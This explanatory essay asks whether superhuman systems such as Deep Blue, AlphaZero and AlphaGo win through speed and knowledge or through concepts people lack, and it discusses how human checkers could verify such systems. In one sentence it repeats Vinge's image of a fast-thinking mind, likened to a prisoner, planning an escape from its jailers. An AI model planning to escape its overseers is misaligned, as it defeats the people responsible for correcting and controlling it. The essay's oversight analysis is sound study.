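# Does superhuman performance come from speed and knowledge or from qualitatively new concepts?

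## What superhuman systems do, and what the question asks

A superhuman system is a computer system that outperforms the best human experts on a defined task. Chess has had one since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed in 2016, protein structure prediction a few years later, and proving certain theorems in 2026. None of these tasks requires general ability, and a system can be far better than people at one of them and useless at everything else. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such systems "savants" and includes both pocket calculators and protein-folding predictors among them.

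A calculator does roughly what a clerk with a pencil does, only faster and without slips. A patient person could redo any of its sums, and nobody thinks it uses arithmetical concepts that mathematicians lack. On one view, the newer systems likewise do what experts do, but with more speed and knowledge. On the other view, they work partly with concepts that people do not have. People who hold these views can agree about every game result and every correct prediction, but they disagree about what produces the results, and so about what a person would need in order to check them.

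### Measuring strength

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. Count a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation (FIDE), gives this formula as a close approximation to FIDE's official tables. For a lead of 75 points, D/400 is 0.1875, 10 to the power −0.1875 is about 0.65, and E is 1/1.65, or about 0.61. The table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) gives 0.60 for any lead from 69 to 76 points. The stronger player takes about six points out of ten, an edge that shows over a long match but is easy to miss in a single game. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The gaps at the top of the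 human list are small. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind him, which gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.52 against either.

A chess rating holds only within the pool of players whose games produced it, so a rating from engine tournaments can't be compared directly with one from FIDE's list. Draws also narrow rating gaps, even when one player wins nearly all the decisive games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, won 155 games and lost six against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. The other 839 games were draws, so AlphaZero scored 57 per cent, which by the rating formula is a gap of only about 50 points.

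Ratings are of limited use for this question mainly because they summarize only results. Two players can reach the same rating even if one calculates further and the other judges better.

### How an AlphaZero-type engine picks a move

Older chess engines combine human knowledge with extensive search, examining possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. The version of Stockfish that DeepMind used as an opponent scored each position by adding up weighted features that people had written by hand, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It did this for about 70 million positions a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses a neural network instead of handwritten features. AlphaZero examined only 80 thousand positions a second, but did not lose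 a game to Stockfish in a 100-game match.

The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, in effect a guess at which moves deserve attention. It also outputs a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) that estimates the result of the game. The parts that produce these outputs are usually called the policy network and the value network, although in AlphaZero they share all but their last few layers.

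Monte Carlo tree search then uses these guesses to choose a move. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches, growing it through many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the root and follows one move after another, preferring moves with a high average value so far, a high probability from the network and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position. The search adds the position to the tree and uses its value to update the average of every move on the path to it. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move at the root that the simulations visited most often.

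Suppose the policy network gives a capture a probability of 0.5 and a quiet retreat 0.02. The first simulations mostly follow the capture. If the positions a few moves later turn out badly, the capture's average value falls, more simulations go to other moves, and the retreat may finish with the most visits. So the search can favor a move that the network rated unlikely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how the network also keeps the search small. The policy limits the breadth of the tree, because unlikely moves get few visits, and the value estimate limits its depth, because the search can stop at a position without playing the game out.

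Training links AlphaZero's network to its search. AlphaZero began with random settings and the rules of chess, and it used no human games. It played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, with 800 simulations for each move. After each game, DeepMind's algorithm moved the network's value estimate towards the actual result and its policy probabilities towards the distribution of visits that the search had produced. The second adjustment matters because it turns calculation into something like intuition. The network comes to propose at once what the search took 800 simulations to find, and the next round of search starts from that better guess.

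A protein-structure model such as AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence as input, usually together with the sequences of related proteins. It predicts the 3D position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

### Concepts, recombined and new

The answer depends on what counts as a concept. Before trying to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) defined a concept in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. They also require that a concept can be taught to another player or model and help it with cases it has not seen, as people who learn what a beak is can use it to identify birds. A memorised reply to one chess position does not meet this requirement, however good the reply.

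Experts can know every concept behind a way of playing and still never play that way. AlphaZero seems to value material less than people do, and it gives up pieces early for gains that come much later, often in the activity of its remaining pieces. Any club player understands material and piece activity, but AlphaZero seems to weight them differently. These are recombined concepts, meaning familiar concepts that are used together, or ranked in importance, in a way that experts do not use them.

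A new concept is one that experts lack and cannot define briefly in the terms they already have. Without the limit on length, anyone could define any chess pattern by listing all the positions that show it, and nothing would count as new. The limit is imprecise. A one-sentence definition is brief and a list of ten thousand positions is not, but reasonable people will disagree about a definition that fills a chapter.

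### Where the strength might come from

Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: the machine's computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. They set computing power aside and, for simplicity, call the other two together "superhuman knowledge". This suits their aim of finding things worth teaching, but evidence for superhuman knowledge in their sense can be evidence for recombined concepts, new ones, or both, and readers have to look at each case to tell which.

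Their list also has no obvious place for breadth. A system might combine the knowledge of a thousand specialists and outperform each of them using only ideas that people already have. This kind of breadth belongs with speed, under the first view.

A system's performance can also come from more than one of these sources. AlphaZero searches more positions than any person could, and it judges them with a network that took a vast amount of computing to train. Its strength therefore comes from computing power in one sense, but this doesn't answer the question, because training may have produced concepts in the network or only a great many quick habits.

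The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction for minds in general. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", while a quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom's third form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system. The definition of quality superintelligence doesn't explain what "qualitatively smarter" means. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, is more helpful. It describes a quality superintelligence as one that can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster or better at the things people can do. The summary compares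 this gap to the one between people and other animals.

Bostrom had general intellects in mind, but his distinction also applies to chess engines, which do only one thing. An engine resembles a speed superintelligence if a strong player with enough time could find its moves by the same method. A grandmaster looks at hundreds of moves per decision. In the 2017 match, each program had a minute per move, enough for AlphaZero to examine nearly five million positions and Stockfish more than four billion. A person who examined one position a second, without sleep, would need about eight weeks to match AlphaZero on a single move and more than 130 years to match Stockfish.

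Even these figures are too favourable to the person, because they assume the person can judge each position as well as the network does. Eight weeks, or several people and a computer, might be enough if that judgement rests on familiar concepts, but more weeks do not help if it rests on concepts the person lacks. Trazzi and Yampolskiy similarly argue that an AI limited to human speed by its hardware could still be qualitatively superior.

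The distinction between the forms may not last, either. According to the same summary, each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so their indirect reach is the same even though they are good at different tasks. An ordinary thinker that was fast enough could use the extra time to invent new concepts, as people have. So a finding that today's systems rely mainly on speed would not show that their successors will too.

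### Checking an answer and understanding it

Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying, but the multiplication doesn't show how anyone found the two factors. One way to find them is to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A schoolchild can check each of those steps without knowing why anyone would think of writing 8,100 − 49. Someone who understands the method knows that a number slightly below a perfect square may be a difference of two squares, so they can factor 9,991 by trying 100² − 3², which gives 97 times 103.

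Confirming an answer, confirming each step towards it and understanding why it is right are different things, and people who talk about "checking" an AI system often confuse them. Only understanding involves having the concept, and it passes the transfer test because it can be applied to the next number.

Verifying a result and understanding it are also distinct in practice. Researchers can measure a protein's structure and find that a prediction was correct, even though the model supplied no steps to inspect. A computer program can confirm every line of a formal proof that no person has understood. A mathematician can also understand the idea of a proof but miss an error in one of its lines.

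A checkable step is one that a competent person can confirm or refute on its own in a reasonable time. Decomposition means breaking a result into checkable steps that together establish it. Steps can all be true without establishing the result. For example, ten true statements about a bridge do not show that it will stand if none of them concerns the foundations.

Chess shows that a decomposition can exist but be too large to use. The claim that a move wins by force breaks down into an answer to every possible reply, at every turn until checkmate. A beginner can check any single branch to the end, but most positions have far too many branches for anyone to check them all. AlphaZero does not produce such a proof tree in any case. Its search averages the network's estimates over the positions it visited, and a high visit count is a reason for confidence in a move but does not explain why the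 move is good.

### Three tools for looking inside a network

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its 20 main layers outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations. These numbers encode whatever the network has computed about the position. Three tools for interpreting activations recur in the evidence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test whether it carries a given piece of information. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took positions from human games and computed the value of a human concept for each one, such as how mobile the pieces are. They then looked for a weighted sum of a layer's activations that would reproduce this value, and tested it on positions they had held back. One control, a probe trained directly on the network's input, shows how much of the concept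 was easy to read off the board before the network processed it. A second control, a probe trained on random targets, shows how well a probe can appear to succeed when there is no concept to detect. McGrath and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows a correlation, so the information is present but the network may not use it. Probing also requires a concept that somebody can already specify, so it cannot by itself discover a new one.

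Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information carried by a particular part of its activity. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as two chess positions that differ only in where one bishop stands, and stores the activity from the first run. During the second run, the researcher overwrites part of the network's activity with the stored values and lets the computation continue. If the chosen move switches to the one from the first position, the output depends on the information in that part. If the move doesn't change, either that part doesn't matter for this decision or another part provides the same information. Patching supports causal claims because it is an intervention, though it can create a combination of activity that no real position would produce.

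A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original activity and penalises using many features at once, so a list of many thousands might contribute only a few dozen to any one position. Because nobody specifies the features in advance, a feature could correspond to something people have no name for. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A feature that nobody can interpret might be a new concept or an accident of the training, and determining which requires evidence beyond the autoencoder itself.

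### Why the answer matters to a checker

The people responsible for a system's work are nearly always slower than the system. Slower human verification means giving people more time, and perhaps tools, to check what the faster system produced. This can work if the system's strength is speed and breadth, but the checkers need hours, colleagues from other specialities and a way to divide the labour. Verification is harder if the system recombines familiar concepts, because checkers who recognise every piece of the reasoning may still reject a correct result whose priorities conflict with what their profession teaches. If the system uses new concepts, extra time helps little until the checkers learn them, and until then they can confirm only the outcome.

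Judging a move by its outcome, without following the steps behind it, is tolerable in chess because the outcome arrives within hours and a mistake loses a game. When an error comes to light only after people have acted on an answer, checking the outcome is too late, and a checker who cannot follow the steps has to decide beforehand whether to trust the system.

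## The case for speed, memory and accumulated knowledge

Deep Blue is the clearest example of a superhuman system whose strength came from speed and existing human knowledge. According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), it examined about 200 million positions a second in the 1997 match, while Kasparov examined two. At Kasparov's rate, a person would need more than three years to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did in one second, and about 570 years to match a three-minute move.

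Deep Blue's designers cared more about what each chip could evaluate than about how fast it ran. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives a rate of 2 to 2.5 million positions a second for each of the machine's 480 chips, and explains that a faster design seemed too risky in the time before the match. The designers wanted each chip to hold every evaluation term from the chess books, plus extra terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. Chess players therefore supplied the concepts, and Deep Blue applied them to far more positions than a player could. A grandmaster who disagreed with one of its evaluations could in principle have checked the terms and found the one that was wrong.

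The same explanation might extend to systems that learn. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each seemed smarter than the last, although they differed mainly in computing power and training data. Machines can also pass on knowledge more easily than people, who each have to start learning from the beginning. As Bostrom (2009) notes in the short essay *Superintelligence*, a new copy of a machine can start with everything its predecessors learned. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Deep Blue, because more data and computing might give a network more human knowledge or might let it form concepts that nobody wrote down, and performance would improve in the same way in either case.

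### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the far more general claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation, so other minds can differ from human ones only in speed and memory. He is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

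Deutsch sets out the reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*. Half of it concerns hardware and half software, and together they need four premises:

1. Thinking is computation, in brains as in machines.
2. The brain is Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run.
3. People can extend their speed and memory to match any other mind, if necessary with the same technology that made the other mind fast.
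4. No concept is inherently incomprehensible to people, so they can acquire whatever program understanding it requires.

Deutsch argues that if certain concepts needed specialized hardware, that hardware could only be another computer, so a brain that lacked it could use an artificial device instead.

Superhuman systems compute, and most computer scientists would say that brains do too. A person can run any program, but only with as much paper as the task requires. A brain alone has a fixed amount of memory, and a machine with fixed memory is not Turing-complete. Such a machine can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length. AI systems are also finite, so this limit doesn't make them different in kind from people.

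Deutsch's remarks about apes show why the claim about concepts is the hardest to establish. He guesses that an ape's brain could run the program of a human mind, although installing it would take intricate changes to the neurons. If so, apes have adequate hardware and still do not understand quantum theory. Universal hardware is then not enough for understanding, and the case for people has to rest on their software. *Why do people think humans are stupid*, an online essay, makes a similar distinction about ants. An ant's nervous system may be a universal computer, but nobody can teach an ant to carry out arbitrary computations. People can learn to do so, and they worked out how by themselves. This is good evidence that people have passed a threshold that ants have not, but it leaves open whether there is a higher one.

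Deutsch answers that anyone who proposes such a limit should explain why it exists. He accepts that some mathematical propositions are undecidable because the proof gives a reason. The suggestion that human brains might be too small comes with no comparable reason, and in his book he likens it to an appeal to the supernatural. This is a fair reply to Rees, who offers only an analogy, but it doesn't establish that people can learn every concept. Deutsch also grants that his view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

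Deutsch's universality argument is about what people could eventually learn, so even if it succeeds, a superhuman system could have concepts that people lack today. Patel asked him whether adults who cannot add up a bank deposit slip could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, but added that people whose culture had no place for logic would have to learn much more about a civilization than its language. Experts might likewise be able to learn a superhuman system's concepts only after a long education that nobody yet knows how to give.

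### From universal computers to understanding

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two of his computers. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, apart from responding to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects the same is true of minds. Aliens a billion years old would have plenty to tell us, he says, but we could understand it with enough patience "and a very large notebook".

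Aaronson draws on the same theory in *The Singularity Is Far*, where he rejects the idea that future AIs will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He writes that no model of computation is as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, which have a fixed memory. All machines above a certain threshold can simulate one another and differ only in speed. If AIs were people who thought ten thousand times faster, we could still understand history, but only by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

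Both arguments infer what a person can understand from what a machine can compute, but the theory of computation covers only machines. A commenter on Egan's interview pointed out that the chess program Rybka plays about 400 Elo points better than Chessmaster on the same hardware. Universality guarantees that either program's computer could run the other program, but it doesn't make Chessmaster's judgement as good as Rybka's. Aaronson's later writing also gives more weight to quality. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he describes a superintelligence as exceeding the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He says he does not mean memory or calculation speed.

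### Carrying out the computation by hand

In a note to his chapter on the forms of superintelligence, Bostrom adds that a person can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, very slowly, and so can solve any problem that a computer can solve. If that is right, a quality superintelligence might only do faster what a person could do with enough time.

An engine that examines 60,000 positions a second, close to AlphaZero's rate, examines 3.6 million in a minute. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about 208 days without rest. Twenty people working eight-hour days could finish in about a month. On these figures, the engine's advantage looks like one of speed, which a group of people could overcome with enough time.

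But in those five seconds the person uses their own judgement of the position. To reproduce the network's evaluation, they would have to do its arithmetic. In AlphaZero's network, each of the 16,384 numbers from one processing step is a weighted sum of up to 2,304 numbers from the step before, so one step takes about 38 million multiplications. The network performs 38 such steps, or about 1.4 billion multiplications, to evaluate a single position. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 227 years to evaluate one position and more than 800 million years to reproduce the engine's one-minute search.

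The time needed is a smaller difficulty than understanding the calculation. A single operation might multiply 0.37 by −1.2, and the clerk could not tell from it whether it concerned the safety of the king or the value of a pawn. A person working through one of Deep Blue's evaluations would recognize familiar ideas in its handwritten terms, but in AlphaZero's they would see only numbers, and they would reach the network's evaluation without learning the reasons for it.

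The philosopher John Searle raised a general form of this objection in 1980 with his Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages, giving good answers without understanding them. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) replies that the room is impossible if the rulebook is a table of every question and its answer. Such a table would grow exponentially with the length of the questions, and its user would be too slow to pass for a Chinese speaker. This is a good reply to the table, but a neural network is a much more compact rulebook. AlphaZero's network has a little over 20 million stored numbers, which would fill some 20,000 pages at a thousand to a page. A person could follow that rulebook correctly, however slowly, without learning why the recommended move is good.

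Defenders can answer that the clerk can do more than follow instructions. While working through many evaluations, the clerk might notice patterns in the numbers, name them and test them, as scientists do with natural processes. That is a plausible route to understanding, but the discovery would come from studying the computation, and being able to carry it out would not guarantee that the clerk would discover anything.

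### When a slowdown becomes exponential

Some gaps in speed are so large that calling them differences of degree is misleading. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that computer scientists classify methods by how the time they need grows with the size of the problem, n. A method is efficient if its time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. When n is 1,000, n² is a million and 2ⁿ has 302 digits. A computer could in principle look for a proof by trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand binary digits, but the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before it finished. Aaronson compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

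This doesn't refute the hand-simulation argument directly. A clerk who carries out a program's steps by hand is slower by a fixed factor per step, about 400 trillion for the engine above, whether the position is easy or hard. The known exceptions involve quantum computers, which ordinary methods apparently cannot imitate in some cases without an exponential slowdown, but AlphaZero ran on conventional chips.

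The exponential gap matters when people don't have the system's program and must find the answer their own way. If the system has a shortcut that they lack, they may have to search everything the shortcut skips, and extra speed helps little. With 2ⁿ possibilities, searching a thousand times faster increases the n they can handle by only about ten. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a thousandfold speedup lets a search that skips nothing look about two half-moves further ahead. On this measure, Deep Blue's hundred-million-fold speed advantage over Kasparov amounts to only about five half-moves.

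Kasparov nevertheless won one of the six games in 1997 and drew three. His sense of which moves to ignore made up for most of the enormous difference in how many positions he and Deep Blue examined. This counts against any account that relies on speed alone, because a machine could also acquire such judgement, and its judgement could differ from a grandmaster's. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, and networks of this type still play well without search.

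Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker disagreed about a similar case in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Aaronson imagined a simulation of Albert Einstein that runs a thousand times faster than Einstein did. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker objected that the space of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching it a thousand times faster would hardly help. He added that progress depends on looking in the right small region. Aaronson replied that the simulation already had Einstein's talent for finding that region, because it was a copy of him.

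Both points can be right, since speed multiplies the value of whatever concepts a thinker already has. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in a comment on the debate that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atomic theory would likely produce thousands of mediocre papers. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's fast-thinking dog is a more extreme example. Aaronson's Einstein shows that speed can be enough to make a system superhuman, but Aaronson starts with a mind that already had unusually good ideas.

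### Memory, lifespan and tools

People forget, die, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Another commenter on Egan's interview argued that conscious understanding needs enough working memory to model many relationships simultaneously. If so, someone could read every page of an explanation without grasping the whole.

Deutsch accepts that there are practical limits on what can be computed. Some instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He treats these as limits of time and memory, which apply to every physical computer, and thinks that people can push them back just as machines can. Writing is the oldest way to do this. A mathematician who has proved one part of a long argument can write down the result, forget the details and use the result in the next part. They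 can therefore build a very large argument while holding only a small amount in mind at any moment.

Institutions extend this from one person to many. Bostrom says that scientific journals and peer review raise humanity's collective intelligence, as do personal aids such as notepads and spreadsheets. No one could learn all of modern physics in a lifetime, but physicists rely on one another's results and teach them to their successors. This is a strong reply to the objection that human memory and lifespan are too limited, provided that the work can be divided into parts whose results can be understood on their own.

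If a billion people could divide AlphaZero's 800 million years of multiplication perfectly among themselves, they would finish in about ten months, but none of them could say why the engine preferred its move. To use each other's work as physicists use a colleague's theorem, they would need a short description of what large blocks of the arithmetic do.

Computers might help to find such descriptions. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as both an object of knowledge and a tool that extends what people can know, but notes that many AI systems are opaque. A tool that turned a network's activity into ideas a person could test would support Deutsch's optimism, while one that only certified the network's answer would leave the person in the same position as the clerk. Bostrom expects that machines may also have better architectures and better ways of learning,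 and thinks these may matter even more than speed and memory.

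## The case for concepts that humans lack

Speeding up a mind doesn't necessarily make it better. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge uses this point to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge thinks even this could be dangerous, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have almost two years to plan an escape for every minute that passed for them. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though Vinge admits it is hard to say precisely what. He imagines a dog's mind running very fast and wonders whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

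A dog that thought much faster would presumably still lack something that extra time does not supply. If a gap like this separates dogs from people, another might separate people from some machines. A person could then study such a machine's reasoning for a lifetime without understanding it.

Bostrom's argument for quality superintelligence also starts from the difference between people and other animals, but *Superintelligence 5* adds a comparison between people with and without particular cognitive abilities. This second comparison is more telling in some ways, because the people have brains of similar size and speed and may share a language and an education. Someone with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see a friend's eyes, nose and mouth clearly and still not recognize the face. Looking longer doesn't produce the recognition other people have at a glance. If some people lack an ability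 that most have, there may also be abilities that everyone lacks.

A machine could have one of these abilities without being brilliant in general. Bostrom expects digital minds to have, among other advantages, powerful dedicated software, comparable to the human visual system, for subjects in which people have to rely on slow general reasoning. A chess network, for example, might process a position as a whole, the way people recognize a face, while a human player reasons about it piece by piece.

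### The universalist's reply

Universalists, who hold with Deutsch that people can understand anything that has an explanation, can accept all of the dog example except its conclusion. The dog is limited by how its mind works, and Vinge adds that a cleverly rewired dog mind, run at high speed, might give a different result. People rewire themselves to some extent whenever they learn. A student who has learned algebra can solve problems that made no sense to them a year before. Dogs may therefore fall short of the same threshold as ants, because they cannot keep extending their repertoire as people can.

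A similar reply applies to face blindness. Many people who have it learn to identify their friends by hair, voice or walk, which takes longer but gives the right answer. Bostrom's view that the forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach also supports this reply.

The reply defeats the inference from animals, because conceptual gaps between animals and humans are poor evidence of a similar gap between humans and something more capable. The slower route has a weakness, though. A human substitute for a machine's judgement might agree with it in ordinary cases and fail in unusual ones, just as a person who knows a friend by her hair will walk past her after a haircut. Those unusual cases are often where a checker most needs the substitute to work. Neither side's argument from animals can show whether AlphaZero or any other existing system has a concept that people lack.

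### Kim's overlapping circles

Been Kim, who studies the interpretation of neural networks at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap is what both people and machines know, H − M is what only people know, and M − H is what only machines know. Schut, Kim and their colleagues complain that most attempts to interpret AI systems have looked only at the overlap and tried to fit the rest of the machine's knowledge into it. For instance, when people studied AlphaZero's games by hand, they noticed that it liked to advance pawns near the edges of the board. This observation is useful, but chess players made it in terms they already had, and they could not have used this method to find anything they had no terms for.

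Kim expects the machine-only part to matter because it is the part experts could learn from. A system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors is useful even if nobody knows how it works. If doctors could learn the reasons for its diagnoses, they could also combine them with their own knowledge and apply them to problems the system never faced. Kim thinks this kind of teaching may require new language.

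The machine-only part, like the term "superhuman knowledge", covers both recombined and new concepts. Schut and colleagues' most famous example of it, a single move in a game of Go, could involve either kind.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players regularly use shoulder hits nearer the edge, but on the fifth line the move seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side.

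Commentators at first took the move for a mistake. One of them, the American professional Michael Redmond, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply. The European champion Fan Hui, who was advising DeepMind, said he had never seen a human play such a move, but within about ten seconds he saw how it worked with AlphaGo's earlier stones.

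Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him that it was creative (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Hassabis, DeepMind's head, makes a stronger claim in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). He calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. He takes the move as a sign that the program could go beyond imitating experts and find entirely new strategies, although he adds that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go.

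People often support this reading with Google's estimate that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance a human would play move 37. As Dean explains, the estimate comes from a network that DeepMind had trained to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. It therefore describes what those players tend to do and doesn't measure how good the move was or how hard it would be to understand.

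Moves with such a low probability are also not necessarily rare as a group. A Go position offers about 250 possible moves. If 100 of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, people would play one of them about once in every 100 turns, which is more than once in a typical game of 150 moves. Most would be bad moves, but Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won after AlphaGo answered that move with a mistake. Since a human found that move, a probability of 1 in 10,000 does not by itself show that a move depends on a concept that humans lack.

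Stronger programs have since made the move look less mysterious. The main developer of the Go program KataGo reports, in a comment on the online forum question *What was so great about Move 37*, that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. This is 2,500 times the earlier figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because AlphaGo's imitation network predicted what people would play, whereas KataGo's network learned from self-play which moves tend to be good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move.

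This is evidence against the view that superhuman performance comes from speed alone. According to KataGo's developer, the move involves no critical tactics that a deep search could resolve. The likely continuations are fairly obvious, and the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be good for the next 50 to 100 moves. AlphaGo apparently had this judgement, which professionals in 2016 lacked.

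But the developer's account does not fit Hassabis's word "decisive". KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes over move 37 and the next few moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. After the game, the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). A stone that proves useful a hundred moves later may show foresight, but it may also prove useful because strong players look for ways to use the stones already on the board.

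Move 37 was a shoulder hit, which was an old idea, but people were surprised that AlphaGo rated it worth playing in that position. The move therefore shows good judgement that experts did not share, but it does not show that AlphaGo had a concept they could not define.

### Familiar concepts in a different order

On an intermediate view, superhuman systems mostly add recombined concepts like this one. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains several of the program's strangest habits in ordinary Go vocabulary. According to a proverb, building along the second line from the edge leads only to defeat. In one game AlphaGo placed six stones in a row on that line, for only four points of territory, because this kept the opponent's stones apart. AlphaGo also invaded corners much earlier than theory recommended. Professionals disliked the early invasion because the usual sequence makes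 the opponent strong on the outside, but AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of that sequence.

Experts and programs can also agree on the features of a position but weigh them very differently. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan and two world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, analyse a game that the program played against itself. At one point the champions called the game one-sided in White's favour, while AlphaGo estimated White's chance of winning at 51.5 per cent. Later in the game, White made a move that seemed to give away points, and the three of them took several hours to explain it. Their explanation consisted of ordinary sequences showing what would happen after different Black replies, so in that case they had lacked calculation rather than concepts.

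Fan thinks AlphaGo's advantage comes partly from its freedom from prejudice, since human players sometimes reject a move because it clashes with their training or they fear ridicule. Schut and colleagues make a similar conjecture about chess. People learn which concepts are supposed to be relevant in which positions, while AlphaZero worked out those links for itself. In one of their examples, most players would capture a pawn and continue their attack on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. Every chess player knows what regrouping is, but few would think of it in this position.

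The problem with all this evidence is that people can explain a machine's move only in terms they already have, so their explanations will make it look like a recombination of familiar ideas whether or not it is one. KataGo's developer doubts that a verbal explanation of move 37 could do more than stop people from asking about it. The test of an explanation is whether people can use it to find the next such move.

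### Telling a new concept from a recombined one

Suppose a chess program makes the same kind of surprising retreat in 200 positions. Researchers show experts 100 of these and ask them to define the pattern in a sentence or two, using only terms that chess players had before the program existed. The researchers then mix the other 100 positions with similar ones where the retreat would be wrong, and ask other players to use the definition to tell them apart. If the players can, the concept is a combination of concepts people already had.

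If no short definition works, a new group of players studies the first 100 positions and the program's moves, without any definition. If they then do better on the unseen positions than a control group that spent the same time on ordinary ones, they have learned a new concept, meaning something that transfers to new cases but that experts could not briefly define.

The players might also learn nothing, perhaps because the 200 retreats share no single idea or because the idea is too hard for these players. Training a second network on the same examples would help to decide which. If it quickly learns to find the retreat in unseen positions, the examples do contain something learnable. Schut and colleagues use this kind of test to check that a concept can be taught to another program before they show it to grandmasters.

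The definition test is better at ruling out new concepts than at establishing them. One short definition that works shows that a concept combines existing ones, but failure to find such a definition may only mean that nobody has thought of the right words. The result also depends on the cut-off date for the vocabulary allowed in definitions. Go players can say "shoulder hit" where anyone else would need a paragraph, and if professionals coined a name for the pattern behind move 37, its definition would immediately become short.

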